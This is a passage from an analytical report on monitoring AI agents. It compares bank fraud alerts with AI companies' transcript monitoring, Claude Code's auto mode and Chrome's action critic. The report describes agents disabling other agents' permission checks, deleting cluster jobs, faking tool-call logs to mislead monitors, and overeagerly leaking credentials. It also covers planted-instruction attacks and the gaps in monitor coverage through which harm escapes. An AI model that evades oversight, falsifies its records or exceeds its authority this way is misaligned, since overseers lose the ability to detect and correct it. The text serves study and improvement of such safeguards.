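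But an alert that doesn't lead to a report isn't necessarily false. An investigator may have missed the laundering or combined several alerts into one report. A report also records only a suspicion, so some of the 4% of alerts that led to reports concerned innocent customers. Nobody knows the true precision. The Bank Policy Institute was arguing for changes to the rules, so it had a reason to publicise wasted effort, although the 4% figure is plausible at the base rates involved.

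The surveyed banks that kept track found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their reports. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that about one alert in 600 led to a question from the police. This figure understates how useful the reports were, because investigators can search a central database without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that about 72% of the staff it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports from this system, which also include routine reports on large cash transactions. The police may therefore find the collection valuable even if they never look at most of the reports.

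If reviewers at a company that runs agents dismiss 96% of alerts, the company can't tell from that alone whether the monitor is poor or the reviewers are tired. To find out, it needs to send some of the dismissed cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision.

### Who pays for the mistakes

Card companies have a similar problem when they decline legitimate payments. In 2015, the research firm Javelin estimated that American card issuers wrongly declined $118 billion of purchases a year, compared with $9 billion lost to card fraud. This comparison is old and exaggerates the damage, because many of those customers paid with another card. At the setting described earlier, legitimate purchases made up about four fifths of the money that eBay's existing fraud score flagged in May 2026.

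A bank bears only part of the cost of a wrong decision, which affects the threshold at which it blocks payments. Suppose that wrongly blocking the £4,800 payment costs the bank £10 and its customer £40, and that the bank must refund the payment if it turns out to be fraudulent. The bank then saves money by blocking the payment if the chance of fraud is above 10 / 4,810, or about 0.2%. Counting the customer's costs too would raise the threshold to about 1%, so the bank will block too many payments. If the customer had to bear the whole loss from fraud, the bank would have little reason to block anything. The EU's planned refund rules will probably reduce fraud, but they also give banks a reason to block more legitimate payments.

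The EU regulation on payment authentication takes some account of this trade-off by letting banks with low fraud rates skip strong authentication for some remote payments. It sets these reference rates, which compare the value of fraudulent payments with the value of all payments of that type:

| Largest payment that can skip strong authentication | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
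|---|---:|---:|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Multiplying each amount by its rate gives an expected loss of between 1.5 and 15 cents. Regulators have in effect decided that an extra check is not worth forcing on every customer when the expected loss is so small. The rule also gives banks a reason to be accurate, because a bank with less fraud can skip more checks. A company could set similar limits for agents, for instance by letting a type of action go ahead without approval while its measured rate of harm stays low.

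False alarms do the most harm to people who lose their accounts. Banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to Financial Conduct Authority figures obtained by British newspapers. The figures don't show how many of those customers had done nothing wrong. Customers may find it hard to appeal, because British bank staff can commit an offence by telling a customer about a suspicion report if this could harm an investigation. Someone whose wages go into a closed account may be unable to pay rent, and the bank's fraud figures don't include that harm.

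False alarms from agent monitors are usually less serious, but they also affect some people more than others. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, someone whose agent takes 200 checked actions a day has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm that day. A monitor that scores requests will mostly raise false alarms about people who do unusual things, such as a new business paying all of its suppliers for the first time. A monitor that blocks a particular model affects everyone who uses it, including people whose requests are ordinary. Those users can switch models, but a new business can't avoid having new suppliers.

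### How AI companies review flagged activity

AI companies that monitor their own agents already have far more alerts than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of these, and other AI models summarise and filter the rest. Reading all 100,000 at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours a week, compared with about four hours for the 50. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's figures that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions go to further review.

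Companies use AI models to review flagged transcripts because a first scan can flag too many for people to read. After finding cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. At five minutes per transcript, people would have needed more than 760,000 hours to review the flagged transcripts.

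The weakness of such a system is that harmful actions can be lost at any stage. Suppose that monitors cover 90% of activity and flag 83% of the harmful transcripts they examine, that the filters keep 60% of those, and that human reviewers recognise 80% of what they read. These figures are invented. The share of harmful transcripts that somebody recognises is then

0.90 × 0.83 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 36%

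A company that published only the 83% would make its system look more than twice as good as it is.

GovAI's study of offline monitoring mainly criticizes companies for publishing too little to show how well their monitoring works. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how often the attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks sent to human reviewers, the share that those reviewers escalate, and the delay before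 detection. It also asks that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the other figures would not be very informative.

Companies publish some information on how much agent activity they monitor, but not enough. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) states that developers do not disclose what fraction of internal agent activity they monitor, but cites OpenAI's claim that less than 0.1% of traffic escapes monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, reports that one Anthropic monitor examines 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that uses tools. At the 0.2% rate, even a perfect monitor would miss 499 of every 500 isolated harmful transcripts. According to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all happened in the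 traffic sampled at 0.2%.

The same summary describes an agent that started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. The monitors covered none of these agents, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

Transcripts can also be false. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that agents in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face learned to fake their tool calls, so that the recorded commands no longer matched what they had done. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found such techniques in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. This is a serious problem for monitoring by request, which depends on accurate records. The harness or the service that receives the action should therefore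 make the record, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

Human reviewers are the least tested part of monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who read the alerts at either company. They suggest planting known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. Such tests may overstate how well reviewers perform, because people can be more careful when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested monitors for both companies and could expect more work if regulators required such tests. However, GovAI identified much the same gap.

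Speed matters as well. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A burst of alerts would cause longer delays. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them. Staff would work faster in an emergency and could group similar cases, but a company should find out in advance how much faster they can work.

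### Comparing monitors with the same number of reviewers

Two monitors with different thresholds are hard to compare, because the one that flags more will usually catch more harm. A fairer test is to give both the same review capacity and measure how much harm the reviewers find.

Suppose the company with a million actions a day has 12 reviewers, who together can check about 1,000 alerts a day. Suppose also that, as in an earlier example, one model takes 50% of the harmful actions but only 1% of the harmless ones, and that the monitor always knows which model is acting. The model's name and the monitor's flag are independent signals.

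| What the 12 reviewers check | Harmful actions found per day |
|---|---:|
| 1,000 random actions by the suspect model | 5 |
| 1,000 random actions that the request monitor flagged | 20 |
| Flagged actions by the suspect model, then other flagged actions | 51 |

The request monitor does four times as well as the model's name alone. But adding the name to the request monitor more than doubles the number of harmful actions found, because reviewers then start with a small group of alerts, half of which are real.

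Even a weaker link would help. If the suspect model made 25% of the harmless actions instead of 1%, the combined method would still find about 40 harmful ones. A signal far too weak to justify blocking an action can still help reviewers decide which alerts to read first. This is a better argument for recording the model than any of the identification scores. But it applies equally to other signals of the same strength, and the model's name adds nothing if harm is spread across models in proportion to their use.

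These results come from invented figures. A real comparison would have to test every monitor on the same actions, taken from many models and harnesses and labeled as harmful or not. As with bank rules, some of the labeled actions would have to be ones that no monitor flagged.

The test should include one monitor given only the request, one given only the source, and one given both. It should use both the model's true name and the name inferred by an origin classifier, because the classifier's errors in unfamiliar harnesses could remove most of the benefit shown in the table.

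At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the researchers would need a million actions to get about 100 harmful ones. They could add harmful cases and correct the results for the true base rate, provided the added cases resembled real harm. They should count losses as well as cases, since finding one deleted backup may matter more than finding 50 deleted test files. They would also have to let attackers respond, by changing models to defeat the model-based monitor and changing requests to defeat the request-based one, and then measure again with the same 12 reviewers.

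## Two action checks in use: Claude Code and Chrome

Anthropic and Google both offer agents in which a second AI model checks actions before they run, comparing them with what the user asked for. Neither company lists the acting model's name among the evidence its check considers. Anthropic has published error rates for the check in Claude Code, known as auto mode, but outside researchers have got much worse results on harder tasks. Google has explained how the check in Chrome works but doesn't appear to have published error rates.

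### How auto mode decides

Anthropic keeps a log of harmful things its agents have done inside the company. One agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a live database. Both were overeager attempts to get a job done, and Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly to stop overeager actions and honest mistakes.

Each action goes through up to three tiers. Claude Code immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and specific commands the user has approved in advance. It also allows edits to files in the project folder, because programmers can review and reverse them. Everything else goes to the check, including work the agent hands to other agents. Many users have granted broad approvals, such as permission to run any Python program. Claude Code suspends these in auto mode, because otherwise the most dangerous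 commands would never reach the check.

The check has two stages. First, a model instructed to err towards blocking answers yes or no in a single token. If it flags the action, it receives the same material again and reasons before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the first stage, so only the rest need the slower and more expensive reasoning.

In March 2026, the model worked from more than twenty block rules, which covered destroying data or sending it out, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and bypassing other people's review. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists more than forty. Some protect monitoring itself, such as the rules that bar an agent from writing to its own session transcripts or starting other agents with their permission checks switched off. But Anthropic has also relaxed some defaults. The check now normally allows an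 agent to send code straight to a project's main branch, which it blocked in March.

Many of the rules depend on the action's target. By default, the check trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the code servers set up for it when the session began. A company can add its own servers, storage and web domains by describing them in ordinary sentences. The check ignores any such list stored in the project's own files, because otherwise anyone who could add a file to the project could declare their own server trustworthy.

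No instruction can lift a hard block, such as the built-in rule against sending sensitive data outside, but a user can lift a soft block by asking for the exact action. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "clean up the repo" does not. Limits that a user sets in conversation can disappear, unlike those in a signed payment mandate. Claude Code may drop a message such as "don't push" when it condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that must never happen.

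Authorisation becomes harder to trace when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it were a user's message, so anything it does in response would look authorised. The check therefore examines the instruction before the second agent starts, while it can still compare that instruction with what the user wrote.

When an agent's action is blocked, the agent learns the reason and tries to find a safer way to do the job. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, runs with no user present stopped at that point. Now the action stays blocked but the agent continues.

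### The March results

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would flag 850 and the second would release all but 40 of those. The second stage also releases about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught, but for most coding work the drop in false flags is worth it. The first stage alone is about 11 times as likely to flag an overeager action as a harmless one. With both stages, a flag is about 200 times as likely for an overeager action.

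The 17% miss rate for overeager actions is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The miss rate for leaks is more precise, but Anthropic generated those leaks, and real ones may be easier or harder to catch.

If the errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% gives a chance of 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%, of at least one false block in 100 harmless checked actions. The first stage alone would wrongly block eight or nine of those actions on average.

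The errors probably aren't independent. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the check lacks information about a company's systems, so one company may get many false blocks while another gets hardly any. At 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless checked actions to get 20 false blocks by chance. A session that reaches the limit much sooner probably has either incomplete settings or an agent that keeps trying something it shouldn't.

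Customers' figures don't show how many blocks are correct. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the check is useful. But if a typical session had 26 checked actions, all harmless, false alarms alone would produce a block in 10% of sessions.

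### Why the check needs the user's messages

Anthropic examined the overeager actions that the check had missed and found that the checking model had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user wrote "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the model accepted this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but every version did more harm than good.

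Anthropic also ran an ablation, comparing versions of the check that received different information. Adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the check worse at catching overeager actions. The version that received only tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on giving the check tool calls and the user's messages. It has not published error rates for the rejected versions, so the size of these effects is unknown.

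This is the most direct evidence so far on what a request-based monitor needs. A request to delete a branch looks the same whether or not the user wanted it deleted, so the monitor needs information about what the principal authorised. It doesn't need information about why the agent made the request, because Anthropic's defence is to block an unauthorised deletion whatever the cause.

Anthropic didn't test the model's identity in the ablation, so the results don't show that it is useless. A model's name would also be less informative in auto mode, which normally runs only Claude models, than at a bank that receives requests from every company's models.

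### Human approval and automated approval

The August 2026 study in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands also measured auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The totals that Anthropic published give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
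| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding a person who clicks through every request would hardly have improved on auto mode.

People may be better reviewers when they are asked a more interesting question. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a job. Users probably reject many of those plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections suggest that people read plans.

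The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But for many users the realistic alternative is no check at all, since about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

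This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when he works on production infrastructure, to verify each tool call by hand. If others do the same, manual sessions would include more work where mistakes are serious, and would look worse even if people and auto mode caught mistakes equally well.

### Tests by outside firms

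Anthropic brought in two outside firms to attack auto mode. One of them, Apollo Research, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. On those attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

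Most of this improvement came from giving the check more information about each action's target. It can now look up whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends anything there. The same command may be routine if the repository belongs to the user's team and a serious leak if anyone can read it. The check also looks for unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. An agent can't change these facts by describing its action more persuasively.

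Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the difficult question of when a monitor should step in. Suppose an agent has written a script that would leak data but hasn't run it. Blocking such scripts at once will also stop a lot of harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent the leak. Apollo plans to run more red-teaming tests for AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they are useful.

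Anthropic commissioned the other firm, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that use planted instructions. The firm ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check, or about 2 in 2,160 if there were three such models and each faced every attempt. Because these models resisted nearly all the attacks without a check, the test reveals almost nothing about auto mode.

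Results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are clearer evidence that a check can help. When Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of the review system shortly before the results came out. The test also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so it left out protections in both companies' own browser products.

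The gap between 0.09% and 19.03% means that a bank or website worried about planted instructions might gain a good deal from knowing which model is acting, provided the weak model is uncommon. Suppose that planted instructions cause all the harm, that every model meets them equally often, and that GPT-5.6 Sol takes 1% of all actions while models as resistant as Claude take the rest. Sol's name would then have a likelihood ratio of about 68, which is strong evidence of harm. If Sol took half of all actions, the ratio would be only about 2.

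### Independent tests

Anthropic ran, commissioned or collaborated on all of the tests described so far. Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, extent or risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones.

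One reason is that more than a third of the actions were edits to files in the project folder, where the check doesn't operate. Even among the 160 actions that did reach the check, it blocked only 29.7% of the dangerous ones, along with 31.9% of the harmless ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so on these tasks a flag was not evidence that an action was dangerous.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and don't regard the two results as contradictory. That seems right, because when requests are vague the check mainly has to judge consent, and Anthropic had already found that it did this badly. Anthropic has also changed the check considerably since April. Still, people often give vague instructions, so a company should not assume that a ratio of 200 applies to its own work.

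A later test looks at another weakness: a short command can run a long program. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, the identical command also deletes the source code because someone wrote the project's clean-up instructions that way.

Wu and colleagues' solution, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection. It records which files changed, which secrets the program read and what the program tried to send. A language model compares this record with the user's request, and Caper then either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 risky coding tasks, and on 102 tasks of their own in which a program does hidden damage. Each of the 102 is paired with a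 harmless task that has the same request and command. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a Chinese company.

| Check | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-damage tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Auto mode used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to make decisions in this test, and Anthropic's usual model might have done better or worse. Wu and colleagues also designed the hidden-damage tasks to contain the kind of harm that Caper can detect. But Caper used the same GPT model as auto mode, so comparing the last two rows is a fair test of how much the extra information helped.

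The extra information helped far more than extra conversation did. On the hidden-damage tasks, a version of Caper that received only the command and the report of its effects left 1% of tasks harmed. The full version, which also received the user's request and earlier dialogue, left 7.8% harmed. As in Anthropic's ablation, more context made the check worse. However, nobody had asked for any of the hidden damage, so a check could do well on these tasks without knowing what the user wanted, which it could not do on ordinary work.

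Wu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V3.2 without any check, and it caused harm on 52.7% of the SABER tasks, compared with 19.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash. If each model did half of such tasks, learning that DeepSeek-V3.2 was acting would roughly double the odds of harm (a likelihood ratio of about 2). A deployer could instead choose the safer model. In this test, switching from DeepSeek to GLM prevented more harm than adding auto mode to GLM did.

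Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Johann Rehberger, an outside security researcher, had found an attack that usually got past auto mode. Earlier that month, Willison had accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage, which limits the harm even when a check fails.

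### Chrome's critic and site limits

Google's agent in Chrome can click, type and move between websites for a user. Its main new danger is instructions planted in web content, because anyone can write a product review or place an advertisement that the agent will read. Parker (2025), of Chrome's security team, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. After the main model chooses an action, the critic checks whether that action serves the user's stated goal. If it doesn't, the main model has to plan again and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

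The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action. Parker doesn't list what the metadata includes, but it excludes unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach the critic directly. Anthropic's design also keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decision. Parker concedes that metadata alone gives the critic less context but considers its job simpler.

Chrome also limits the agent to sites that a separate component selects as relevant to the task. The full design has one set of sites that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe might read the recipe site and fill a basket at the supermarket's site, but it could not open the user's email. If it encountered a planted instruction to send the user's messages to another site, it could not read the messages or use that site. Google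 first released a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent may click and type.

Attacks on other browser agents show why such limits are needed. Browsers normally stop one site's code from reading another site's data, but an agent can read a page on one site and type its contents into another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) tested whether text planted in a page could make agents do this. Against the BrowserOS agent running GPT-5.4-mini, the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in 21 of 50 combinations of site types, even though BrowserOS already warned its model about planted instructions. These results do not show how well Chrome's limits work.

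Chrome relies on the user to approve or complete the most serious actions. The agent must ask before it signs in with a saved password or opens certain banking or medical sites, which Chrome identifies from a fixed list. Before it makes a purchase or payment or sends a message, it is supposed to pause for permission or ask the user to complete the last step. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause", because a model has to recognise some of these moments and may miss one.

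Anthropic's testers became less careful as they received more requests, so asking rarely should make each request more effective. However, Google has not published data on how carefully Chrome's users respond.

Parker describes automated attacks that Google runs against the agent and uses to measure every change, so the company has success rates that it could publish. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, a later Google article for business customers, claims that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but gives no figures either. No independent test of the critic seems to exist. Meanwhile Google is offering the agent to more people, including paying subscribers in India, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

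### What each check gives up

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Chrome's critic and site limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | User's messages, project instructions and most tool calls | User's goal and metadata about the action |
| Information withheld | Agent's explanations and tool results | Unfiltered content of web pages |
| Hard to judge as a result | Where a value came from and what a program will do | Whether the details on a page are genuine |
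| Treatment of targets | Suspicious of any destination not listed as trusted | Blocks sites that aren't relevant to the task |
| When a person decides | After repeated blocks, or where the user has set a rule | Before sensitive sites, sign-ins, payments and messages |

Auto mode suits a programmer who wants an agent to work for hours, while Chrome's design suits short tasks with one or two important steps. Neither company built its check for paying invoices, but the £4,800 payment shows how much the missing information would cost.

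Auto mode would probably block the payment, because the employee never mentioned the account, and Anthropic wants the check to stop an agent that picks a target the user hasn't named. But employees rarely name account numbers, so the check would also block legitimate payments. The company could fix this by listing its suppliers' confirmed accounts as trusted destinations. The usual account would then pass and the new one would stand out, even though the check never receives the email.

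In Chrome, the email site and the bank's site would both be relevant to the task, and copying an account number from one to the other is part of paying an invoice. The critic would probably find that the payment served the user's goal. The only remaining safeguard would be the final confirmation, where the employee would have to notice that the supplier's account number had changed.
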